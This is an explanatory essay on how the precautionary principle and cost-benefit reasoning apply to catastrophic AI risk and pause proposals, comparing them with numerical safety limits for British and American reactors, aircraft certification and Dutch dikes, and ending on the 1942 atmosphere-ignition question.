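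### Ignoring small risks, and slicing large ones

The usual remedy is to ignore any risk below a cut-off. Lawyers call such a risk *de minimis*, too small to matter, and Justice Stevens's glass of chlorinated water is an example. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson 2024) uses the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that CERN switched on in 2008, as its test case. A few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, feared that it could create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Courts dismissed their lawsuits, and CERN pointed out in its safety review that nature had produced such collisions many times. But the judges couldn't be certain, so a rule against *any* risk of extinction would have stopped the experiment, however valuable the physics.

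A cut-off allows the collider, but a tiny change in credence can then reverse the decision. Suppose a second professor agrees with Rössler and raises the judges' credence from just below the cut-off to just above it. If they must refuse any risk above the cut-off, they now have to stop an experiment they approved the day before, although almost nothing has changed. A blurred cut-off avoids this jump, but a government could then accept a long series of tiny increases in risk, each for a little more national income, and end up with a danger it would have refused if proposed all at once.

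Slicing, or treating one large risk as many small ones, is a more practical difficulty. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies it to AI in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), drawing on work by Johanna Thoma. Each decision to develop or release a slightly more advanced system adds very little to the risk of extinction, but together the decisions may add a great deal. If officials judge one release at a time, the risk falls below any reasonable cut-off and the benefits justify the release, whereas they should be cautious if they judge the whole series. The precautionary principle doesn't specify which of these approaches to take.

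If companies make 10,000 releases in a decade and each carries a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 9.5%. Every company could truthfully call the risk from its own release negligible, and Hubinger could still be about right. Officials can avoid this problem by limiting the total risk over a period, but they then have to divide that allowance among companies. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the longer view, because they have rarely done so on climate change.

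Cut-offs therefore do little to answer the charge of inconsistency. Anyone who defends mild rules because each model adds little risk needs to explain why the combined risk from all models doesn't matter.

### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, defines Knightian uncertainty as a situation where people can identify the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. He thinks nobody has a sound basis for saying whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

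Some economists deny that probabilities are ever unknown, because every choice implies one. Sunstein answers that his dogs also make choices, such as how to react to cars and strange noises, but the probabilities those choices imply are not reliable forecasts. By Sunstein's reasoning, Hubinger's 10% estimate may be sincere and still be a poor basis for a law.

Partial ignorance is easier to handle. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits fall. Similarly, on Jones's baseline figures, the first dollar of AI safety spending pays for itself once the risk of extinction exceeds about a third of 1%. A government that is sure only that the risk is between 1% and 25% should therefore spend something, without having to decide whose estimate is right.

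For deeper ignorance, some philosophers recommend maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example by Stephen Gardiner, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin people should choose B, since a slap is better than a bullet. With known probabilities A might be the better choice, for instance if the chance of the bullet were one in ten million. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Gardiner took three conditions for using maximin from John Rawls's theory of justice:

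1. People have no reliable information about the probabilities.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the result that the safe option guarantees.
3. The other options could have outcomes that people can hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, so that far-fetched scenarios don't trigger the rule. He thought that climate change met these conditions, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions.

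Advanced AI clearly meets the third condition and arguably the first. It meets the second only if people would care little about losing the possible benefits, and in Jones's model they care a great deal. Even the most cautious people in the model would accept a 26.5% risk of extinction if AI also halved the death rate. Someone who expects AI to produce only better software and cheaper advertising could apply Gardiner's rule more easily.

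Maximin also gives little support to a pause in a single country. If another country might build the same system during the pause, the worst outcome is extinction with or without the pause, so the two options tie. Maximin ignores probabilities, so it makes no difference that the pause might cut the risk from 10% to 5%. Tokson, who relies on maximin for AI, would therefore need to propose a measure that could rule out extinction.

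Even when the conditions do hold, critics call maximin trivial, because practically every decision rule supports a precaution that requires giving up almost nothing and prevents an unacceptable disaster. In other cases, maximin can be absurd. The economist John Harsanyi imagined somebody who keeps a terrible job in New York because the flight to a wonderful one in Chicago might crash. Defenders can reply that the probabilities in this example aren't unknown, since airlines publish their accident rates.

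### Sunstein's two principles and his objection

Sunstein proposed two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under one, the irreversible-harm principle, officials who lack information about a harm that nobody could undo should pay something to keep their options open while they learn more, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share later.

Suppose that selling a new chemical would earn $10 billion but carry a 5% chance of doing $100 billion of permanent damage. Selling it now is worth $5 billion on average, which is better than never selling it. But if waiting a year would cut the earnings to $8 billion and reveal whether the chemical is dangerous, waiting is worth 95% of $8 billion, or $7.6 billion. The delay would be worthwhile at any cost up to about $4.7 billion. For AI, this is a good argument for a pause only if researchers would learn something useful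 during it.

Under Sunstein's catastrophic-harm principle, officials should take special precautions against the worst outcomes. People often overlook the expected loss from an unlikely disaster, and politicians delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. The principle corrects for both mistakes, and it allows maximin in some cases of real uncertainty.

Sunstein is nevertheless a leading critic of the precautionary principle in its stronger forms. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he objected that precautions carry risks too, so a principle that forbids risky actions also forbids the precautions against them. For example, a surgeon who withholds antibiotics before an operation risks an infection, while one who gives them routinely helps to breed resistant bacteria. If the possibility of serious harm were enough to rule out an action, the surgeon could do neither. Sunstein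 thinks people usually miss the contradiction because they concentrate on one danger at a time.

In his 2024 paper, he accepts maximin in some circumstances but lists three situations in which eliminating the worst case is a serious mistake: when doing so imposes high risks and costs, when it sacrifices large benefits or possible "miracles", and when it creates uncertain risks of its own. For example, maximin would require banning a technology that could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst, though a society can easily bear a loss of $10 million. He also imagines a country that faces dozens of possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities. If it spends all it can on preventing the first few, it may have nothing left for a terrible but less severe hazard that has a 90% chance of happening.

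Sunstein would therefore have officials ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much would be lost by avoiding it. For advanced AI, the answers conflict. Extinction is worse than anything a pause is likely to cause, but he also writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He offers no formula for resolving this, and jokingly calls his closing paragraphs a "(mildly desperate) request for help". When waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, even if some later prove unnecessary. Supporters of a pause and supporters of mandatory testing could both accept that conclusion, because he doesn't say how strong the measures should be.

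### Steel's three-part principle

The philosopher Daniel Steel gives the most developed answer to Sunstein's objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He describes the objection as a dilemma. Interpreted weakly, the principle means only that uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction, which hardly anyone disputes. A strong interpretation requires precaution against any plausible and serious hazard, and so rules out the precautions it calls for.

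A cut-off doesn't solve this problem, because the side effects of a precaution may exceed the cut-off too. Steel also rejects the reply that a precaution need only address the danger people have in mind, such as infection in the surgical case. A sensible doctor, he argues, would also want to know about resistance. Others argue that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it. But governments act when they regulate, so the duty not to cause harm would count against harmful regulations as well as harmful chemicals.

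Steel's own principle begins with a general requirement that officials avoid any method of deciding that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. This doesn't tell them whether to allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water, but it rules out waiting for certainty before setting a limit. A particular version of the principle then has three adjustable parts, which Steel calls a tripod:

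- a harm condition, which describes how bad the possible damage must be
- a knowledge condition, which sets how much evidence must link the activity to the damage
- a recommended precaution.

A strict version of the precautionary principle might require a ban whenever irreversible harm is possible. A milder version might require switching to a feasible substitute, if one exists, when there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm.

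Proportionality determines which version of the precautionary principle to use. Steel starts from the common idea that a precaution should be more aggressive when a threat is more plausible or more severe, and makes it more exact with two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. *Efficiency* means that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test. In the surgical case, a version that demands action against any possible harm fails the consistency test, so officials have to look for one that supports either giving the drugs or withholding them.

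Steel's principle can apply even when somebody has stated a probability. According to Boyer's (2019) review of Steel's book, Steel defines scientific uncertainty as the lack of a model whose predictions have been well confirmed for the task in question. Hubinger's 10% estimate does not come from such a model, so Steel's principle could cover AI without anyone first settling whether 10% is right.

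### Would the same principle forbid a pause on AI?

Governments have debated a pause since March 2023, when an open letter called on companies to stop developing the most powerful models for six months while people assessed the dangers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Humanity must adopt AI safeguards before it's too late* (2026) calls the letter consistent with the precautionary principle, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the principle in international law already extends to AI. Neither claim shows whether a pause would pass Steel's test.

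Boyer reports that Steel favours a version of the precautionary principle on which governments should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the activity is training AI systems more capable than today's, and the mechanism is recursive self-improvement, which could produce a system nobody can control. Anyone who finds this mechanism plausible has a reason to support a pause. To be consistent, they must also look just as hard for a plausible mechanism by which the pause itself could cause a catastrophe.

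A pause in AI development could mean lost medical progress. At Bostrom's figure for daily deaths, about 310 million people would die during a five-year pause. If AI would have prevented one in twenty of those deaths, the pause would cause about 15 million. Steel counts climate change as a catastrophe because it could seriously harm many millions of people, so he could hardly treat these deaths as an ordinary loss, as he does the few per cent of world output taken by a carbon tax. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a moratorium that would let people keep applying narrow AI systems to biology and medicine, and would allow more uses as understanding of AI improved. Such a pause would avoid much of the harm.

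If Bessent is right that China won't stop, an American pause might also let a less careful developer build the dangerous system first. This outcome is at least as plausible as recursive self-improvement, because it needs the same technology and, beyond that, only an ordinary race between states.

An international pause would reduce this danger but would become harder to enforce the longer it lasted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the smallest chip cluster inspectors must monitor would shrink threefold each year, because better methods would let developers do more with fewer chips. After five years, inspectors would have to find clusters 243 times smaller. If the agreement then collapsed, many groups could build dangerous systems at once. Its supporters would answer that chips and methods would spread faster without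 an agreement.

| Form of pause | How it might cause a catastrophe | Does the same version also forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Six months, by the leading companies | Hardly any plausible route | Probably not |
| Five years, in one country | A less careful rival builds the system first | Yes, if the rival is likely to continue |
| Five years, by international agreement, with medical AI exempt | Secret projects, or a sudden collapse of the agreement | Arguable |
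| Permanent ban on all AI everywhere | Many millions die of diseases that AI could have cured | Probably |

Steel's test therefore doesn't condemn every pause, though Sunstein's objection would suggest it does, but it counts against the pause that is simplest for a legislator to pass. Requiring "some scientific evidence" instead of a plausible mechanism wouldn't necessarily justify that pause, because the stricter standard might exclude the story about uncontrollable AI as well as the story about a rival.

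Efficiency then favours the least burdensome precaution that passes. A six-month pause is far less burdensome than a five-year one, and licensing might be less burdensome still. But this version of the principle calls for a *significant* restriction, and a law that only requires companies to publish their safety procedures restricts almost nothing. Someone who accepts this version and finds the mechanism plausible would be inconsistent to support only disclosure. Critics can therefore argue for a minimum strictness, although the argument depends on accepting Steel's version, and a credence of 1% might trigger that minimum as easily as 10%.

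Critics have reasons to reject that version. Boyer notes that choosing among versions requires value judgements, so the principle isn't ready for officials to apply without discussion. He also finds the principle's foundation too narrow for some of its uses. Steel uses history to justify precaution, arguing that governments have often responded to environmental hazards too late, with great harm, and have seldom done serious harm by acting too early. That record concerns pollution and public health, and it may not apply to a technology that could prevent diseases as well as cause disasters. Nobody has a comparable record for pauses in AI.

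A different defence of precaution relies on consent. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, concede that caution isn't always wise, since heroes and inventors can have good reasons to gamble. But they think precaution becomes obligatory when some people impose a grave risk on others who haven't agreed to it. They borrow an example from Petrenko and McArthur, who hold that it may be acceptable to play Russian roulette with your own life but not with someone else's, however small the chance of a bullet. The lack of consent explains the anger at AI companies better than any calculation of expected loss. Consent is a less decisive argument for a pause, because cancer patients who might have lived longer with advanced AI haven't consented to a delay either.

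### Putting catastrophe first

Some critics think that no amount of adjustment can save the principle as a rule for choosing between options. The philosopher Martin Peterson published a proof to this effect in 2006, and Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends it to cases where people can't fully compare probabilities or values. One of Stewart's results needs only two assumptions:

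- *Precaution*: if one option is sufficiently more likely than another to cause a catastrophe, and neither risk is negligible, choosing the riskier option is unacceptable.
- *Trade-offs*: there is at least one pair of options in which choosing the riskier one, by that same margin, is acceptable.

The two assumptions contradict each other. Anybody who would let the risk of nuclear war rise from 2% to 3% in return for a cure for every disease has accepted a trade-off, and must give up the strict form of precaution if one percentage point is a sufficient difference. Steel objected to Peterson's original proof because it required a benefit that *exactly* offsets an increase in risk, and he saw no way to choose one that wasn't arbitrary. Stewart's version doesn't require an exact balance. Since the second assumption is almost a denial of the first, the proof reveals little about precaution and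 mainly shows that its defenders must choose between the two. According to *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 paper by Stefánsson, most defenders do accept some trade-offs, to avoid sounding absolutist.

Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches took the opposite approach in 2021, and Steel later joined Bartha in developing it. On their model, people should first pick the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and compare ordinary costs and benefits only to break a tie. This removes Sunstein's contradiction because each option's probability includes every route to catastrophe. If continuing AI development carries a 10% risk, and a pause carries a 7% risk from rivals and secret projects, people should pause. They don't need exact figures, only a judgement about which risk is lower. *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023) also applies the model to dividing resources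 among several possible catastrophes.

The drawback is that no benefit, however large, can justify the slightest increase in risk. A pause that cut the risk from 10% to 9.99% would be compulsory even if it stopped medical research for a century. Stefánsson finds this implausible and gives an example, with illustrative figures, of a government considering a lockdown during a pandemic. Its experts agree that without a lockdown at most 999 people will need intensive care, and ministers decide that the economic benefits justify staying open. Then an unreliable expert predicts 1,000, which the government has defined as catastrophic. Since there is some chance that this expert is right, no economic benefit could now justify staying open.

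Stefánsson grants that extinction may be different, because there is a real gap between a few survivors and none. The problem would be serious for other definitions of an AI catastrophe. If the threshold were the Forecasting Research Institute's tenth of humanity, governments could weigh the risk of a disaster that killed 9.9% of people against economic growth, but no amount of growth could justify any added risk of one that killed 10%.

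Stewart considers reversing the order, with a rule that draws on the philosopher Isaac Levi. Officials start with a range of probabilities that they consider reasonable. They discard every option that isn't the best one at any probability in the range, and from the rest they choose the option whose expected result is least bad at its worst point in the range. Suppose that a catastrophe counts as −100. Unrestricted AI is worth +5 if all goes well, strict licensing halves the risk and is worth +3, and a complete halt removes the risk and is worth 0. These invented values give the following choices:

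| Reasonable range for the risk of unrestricted AI | Options that are best somewhere in the range | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 3% | Unrestricted AI | Unrestricted AI |
| 0.1% to 5% | Unrestricted AI, licensing | Licensing |
| 0.1% to 10% | Unrestricted AI, licensing, halt | Halt |

The lowest estimate is the same in every row, and raising only the highest estimate changes the choice from no restriction to a halt. An official who followed this rule would have to decide whether to include an estimate like Hubinger's in the range.

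## Numerical safety limits in nuclear power, aviation and flood defence

Governments decided long ago how much risk they would tolerate for reactors, aircraft and dikes, so officials don't have to choose among rival estimates for each new project. Whoever wants to build or run one has to show that it is safe enough. Critics have these rules in mind when they compare AI companies with Boeing. The rules are strict, but their numerical limits are less binding, and depend more on judgement, than the comparison suggests.

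### British nuclear sites

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that safety officials publish the levels of risk they considered tolerable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then licensed British reactors, responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). It distinguishes an acceptable risk, which people are content to leave as it is, from a tolerable risk, which people put up with for some benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it and wanting it reduced further where possible.

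HSE therefore had three tests. Officials should refuse a risk that is too great, ask for nothing more if it is small enough, and require anything in between to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the present regulator, still uses this scheme. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), an ONR consultation draft, classes a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. For workers the upper limit is one in 1,000. The public's upper limit is close to the risk of dying on British roads in the 1980s, when traffic killed about 5,000 of 57 million people a year. The lower limit is about equal to HSE's estimate of the risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home.

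*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the report of a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, explains that between the two figures, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose a backup pump would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths over a power station's life, and officials value that at £200,000. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify buying the pump for up to £200,000, but under the British rule the operator might have to buy it at £400,000 or more. The law sets no ratio of cost to benefit, but at the Sizewell inquiry officials suggested about 2 for low risks to the public and up to 10 for high ones.

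This duty comes close to requiring strictness to rise in step with probability, which none of the courts' tests did. If the pump removed the same share of a risk ten times as great, its benefit would be ten times larger, and the limit on the ratio of cost to benefit might be 10 instead of 2. The operator might then have to spend up to fifty times as much.

The limits have no legal status. ONR uses them to decide where inspectors should concentrate. An old plant above the upper limit may keep running if its operator shows that no further improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term, and inspectors then want a plan for reducing the risk soon. Otherwise they consider shutting it down.

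A nuclear site operator must hold a licence and produce a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe. The operator's engineers list the faults and hazards that could cause an accident, show that several independent barriers protect against them, and estimate how often all the barriers would fail and how much radiation people would receive. They compare these estimates with the limits and specify the operating rules and maintenance on which the argument depends. Inspectors should not accept a case for a period of heightened risk if it relies only on numerical estimates, or on averaging the risk over a longer period. Where the hazard is high or the risk uncertain, they may concentrate on how bad an accident could be, so an operator does not benefit from arguing that the probability is unknown.

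### American reactors

In 1954 the United States Congress asked for "adequate protection" from nuclear power without defining it. For two decades regulators imagined severe accidents and required plants to withstand them, because nobody could calculate how likely such accidents were. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 provided a way to do so. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how the agency began to set numerical goals after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

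Under the final policy the NRC adopted in 1986, nuclear power should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and its risk to society should be no worse than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives support these goals. For people living within a mile of a plant, the average risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of dying in other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Roughly one American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year and one in 550 dies of cancer, so the objectives come to annual risks of about one in two million and one in 550,000.

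Whether a plant meets these objectives depends partly on the weather and the population nearby, so engineers also use figures for the reactor alone. Damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years. The commissioners left the core-damage figure out of the 1986 policy but endorsed it as a benchmark in 1990. The staff gave up trying to define a large release in 1993, after concluding that any definition would make the figure several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives.

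To estimate the risk of core damage, engineers combine the failure rates of individual parts. Suppose that a plant loses grid power once in 20 years and that each of its two emergency generators fails to start one time in 100. If the generators fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core overheats once in 200,000 years. That is twenty times less often than the benchmark of once in 10,000 years. But if a flood cuts grid power and disables both generators once in 1,000 years, the core overheats ten times more often than the benchmark.

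Such omissions are one reason the NRC treats its figures as goals rather than licensing standards. A plant gets its licence by complying with detailed regulations, and officials use the goals to judge whether those regulations are good enough. Even if every reactor exactly met the benchmark, the United States, with about 95 reactors, could expect core damage about once a century.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC, giving it 18 months to rewrite its regulations and 18 months to decide on each new reactor, according to POWER Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). In March 2026, the NRC completed Part 53, an optional route to a licence. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that risk calculations were mostly supplementary before but are central to Part 53, and that applicants propose their own measures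 of risk and the levels to meet.

The NRC has also proposed to drop its counterpart to ALARP, the rule that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable". The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the rule to telling drivers on a 55-mile-an-hour road to go as slowly as reasonably achievable, according to WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). The dose limits would stay the same. The public's limit is 0.1 rem a year. On the usual assumption that a sievert (100 rem) carries a 5% risk of fatal cancer, a year's exposure at that limit carries a risk of one in 20,000. The NRC expects actual doses to remain far below the limits, partly because work in areas of high radiation is slow and expensive, according to WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026).

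Trump had asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider fixed limits below which radiation doses would count as safe. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the NRC found no scientific support for a dose below which radiation is harmless. Under the proposal, regulators would still assume that doses below the limit can kill, but would no longer require companies to reduce them wherever reasonable. The change could take effect early in 2027.

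### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours

Under American guidance from 1988, cited in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a failure that "would prevent continued safe flight and landing" should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours, or about 114,000 years in the air. Regulators derived the figure from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of them. New aircraft were to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. Regulators then divided that allowance equally among the roughly 100 catastrophic failures they assumed an aircraft could have.

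Dividing up a total this way avoids the slicing problem, in which each small risk looks negligible by itself. However, the total limits the risk per hour, not the number of accidents. If airlines flew 100 million hours a year, it would allow ten crashes from system failures in that year.

No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, so engineers list what each system does and classify each possible failure by its effects. A failure that would greatly reduce safety but usually not destroy the aircraft is allowed at most once in 10 million hours, and a less serious one once in 100,000. For each serious failure, the engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of broken parts that could cause it, and fill in failure rates from tests and service records. If three independent control channels each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given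 hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion.

The engineers must also look for anything that could disable all three channels at once, such as a shared power supply or debris from a burst engine. The design must not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. Software doesn't wear out, so it has no failure rate to put in the diagram. For software that could cause a catastrophe, regulators require the most rigorous development and testing instead of a probability. The manufacturer may sell the aircraft for airline use only after the regulator has reviewed this evidence and certified the design.

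### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish between one accident that kills 1,000 people and 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Many regulators think the single accident is worse. ONR has separate figures for accidents at a site that would kill 100 people or more. The upper figure is one in 100,000 a year and the lower is one in 10 million a year, each a tenth of the corresponding figure for an individual. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes advice from HSE lawyers that judgements of gross disproportion should take account of large numbers of people dying together.

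A group-risk curve plots how often accidents kill at least *N* people against *N*. Officials draw a limit on the graph that slopes downwards, so the tolerated frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. For decades, Dutch planners used a guide value of 0.001/*N*² a year for plants handling dangerous chemicals. Under it, accidents that killed ten or more people could happen at most once in 100,000 years, and those that killed 100 or more at most once in 10 million years.

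Suppose that an invented plant could have three kinds of accident:

| Accident | Deaths | Times per billion years | Accidents at least this deadly, per billion years | Limit | Expected deaths per billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 10 | 6,000 | 6,054 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Gas leak | 100 | 50 | 54 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Gas leak that reaches the town | 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4,000 |

The plant meets the limit at ten and at 100 deaths but exceeds it at 1,000, so its owner must make the worst accident a quarter as frequent. That would prevent 3,000 expected deaths per billion years. The curve doesn't require the owner to halve the number of fires, but doing so would prevent 30,000, so a regulator who wanted only to minimise expected deaths would start with the fires.

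How much extra weight to give large accidents is a political choice. In 1980, advisers to the NRC proposed raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths would count as about 4,000. Halving the fires would still be the better improvement on that milder scale. The NRC did not adopt the weighting in its 1986 objectives.

### Dutch dikes

In 1953 a North Sea flood killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. The mathematician David van Dantzig then argued that builders should keep raising a dike until the next centimetre would cost more than the damage it prevented. The government decided that the dikes of the crowded western provinces should withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. Since 2017 Dutch law has instead set standards for the yearly probability of flooding, using three calculations to produce a separate figure for each of more than 200 stretches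 of dike, dune and dam.

Under the first, which concerns individual risk, nobody living behind a dike should have more than a one-in-100,000 chance a year of drowning in a flood. If three-quarters of a river town's 200,000 residents could leave in time and 1% of the rest would die, a flood would kill one resident in 400. The limit would then allow a flood at most once in 250 years on average.

The second compares the cost of a stronger dike with the losses it would prevent. If a flood would cost €10 billion, including a sum for the deaths, one flood in 250 years means an average loss of €40 million a year. Making floods ten times rarer would save €36 million a year, worth about €1.2 billion today at a 3% discount rate, so the work is well worth doing if it costs €300 million. Making them ten times rarer again would be worth only €120 million, so if that also cost €300 million, officials would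 stop at about one flood in 2,500 years.

The third calculation is for group risk, the chance that many people die at once. A flood would kill about 500 people in this town, so officials might tighten the standard. The law rounds the results to steps such as one in 3,000 and one in 10,000. The actual standards range from one in 300 to one in 100,000 a year, with one in a million for the stretch that protects the Borssele nuclear power station. Managers of the flood defences have until 2050 to meet the standards.

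These stretches of dike all protect people from the same kind of disaster, under the same limit on individual risk, but the strictest ordinary standard is over 300 times as strict as the mildest. To set a standard, a Dutch official has to know how many people live behind the dike, how quickly they can leave and how much it would cost to raise the dike.

### What the limits depend on

These regulators can use numerical limits partly because components fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. Engineers combine service records for pumps, generators and sensors with models of how the parts fit together to estimate the likelihood of accidents that have never happened. Dutch engineers have well over a century of water level records, though they must still extrapolate far beyond them to estimate a once-in-10,000-year storm.

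Someone must also be able to check the applicant's figures and refuse permission. That takes experienced staff, and the NRC has been losing them. In May 2026, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the people who had left were the most senior and experienced, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

It also helps if officials set the limit before anyone makes the estimate. A company that calculates its risk first can easily persuade itself that the result is tolerable, and Koessler and colleagues list protection against such motivated reasoning as one advantage of a limit. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for its EPR design compares the reactor's calculated risks with targets that the British regulator had already published. The American goals were less independent of the estimates, since the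 NRC adopted them eleven years after the first full risk study, and the plants it then sampled already met its health objectives. When Hubinger gave his 10% estimate, no regulator had set a limit to compare it with.

### Accidents that the estimates missed

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. The generators failed together, for a reason outside the plant. Critics often cite such accidents as proof that the estimates are worthless, but the record is less damning for the NRC's benchmark than for more optimistic claims. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had three accidents with large-scale melting: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At one accident in 10,000 years, two would be expected, and the chance of three or more is about 32%. At one in 100,000 the chance is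 only about 0.1%. An operator who claims the lower figure for a typical reactor therefore needs to explain why the past is a poor guide. (There are good reasons to discount Chernobyl, a Soviet design with no Western-style containment building.)

The Boeing 737 MAX exposed a different weakness in numerical limits. Boeing's engineers rated an unwanted activation of the aircraft's new flight-control software as less than catastrophic, partly because they assumed that pilots would correct it within seconds. Because of that rating, nobody had to show that the failure would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The software relied on a single sensor, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Koessler and colleagues warn that a numerical limit can encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates, and classifying a failure as less severe has the same effect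 as a low estimate.

### The price of strictness

Britain hasn't completed a power reactor since Sizewell B in 1995. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers blame excessive caution as well as lost skills. Their example is a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for public exposure from a nuclear site, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The target appears to come directly from the lower limit, since at a 5% risk per sievert, 0.02 millisieverts carries a one-in-a-million chance of fatal cancer. Ministers say the target leads regulators to impose expensive upgrades with no health benefit. They promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law by the end of 2026.

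In its draft, ONR already tells inspectors not to seek further improvements below the lower limit. It also drops that limit's old name, "basic safety objective", which encouraged operators to treat the limit as a target.

Overly strict regulation can cause deaths if it delays a reactor and people burn more coal or gas instead. The NRC's advisers estimated in 1980 that pollution from generating 10 billion kilowatt-hours with coal, about a year's output from a large reactor, would kill between 10 and 200 people. ONR's upper limit for group risk, an accident that kills 100 people once in 100,000 years, averages one death in 1,000 years. Modern gas plants are much cleaner than the coal plants of 1980, but even one death a year from their pollution would be 1,000 times that average.

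### Public dread

Regulation is often stricter for the hazards people fear most than for those that kill most. HSE noted that people seemed readier to tolerate electrical accidents at home, which killed 40 people a year, than more insidious dangers such as poisoning. Radiation is especially frightening because nobody can feel it and it can cause cancer and harm unborn children. Fear can also cause deaths. More than 2,000 people died from the hardships of evacuation and displacement after Fukushima, while the Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation.

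HSE didn't regard these attitudes as mere mistakes. People usually demand far more protection from risks imposed on them than from risks they choose, and HSE thought that experts should advise them but not make the final judgement for them. Counting deaths also leaves out other losses. Fukushima drove about 150,000 people from their homes, but the accident wouldn't count under the NRC's objective for prompt deaths because nobody died promptly of radiation.

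## Deciding on experiments that might cause a global disaster

Regulators of reactors and aircraft can start from records of past part failures. Physicists and biologists have sometimes had to decide whether to run an untried experiment that might kill everyone. Decisions about advanced AI are similar, because there is no record of such accidents there either. In the physics cases, the people who judged the danger mostly belonged to the field that wanted the experiment, and nobody had set a limit on acceptable risk beforehand.

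### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, asked whether a nuclear explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the next layer of air until that fused too, and so on around the world. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, studied the problem. He recalled in an interview with Horgan that he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" (*Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, 2023).

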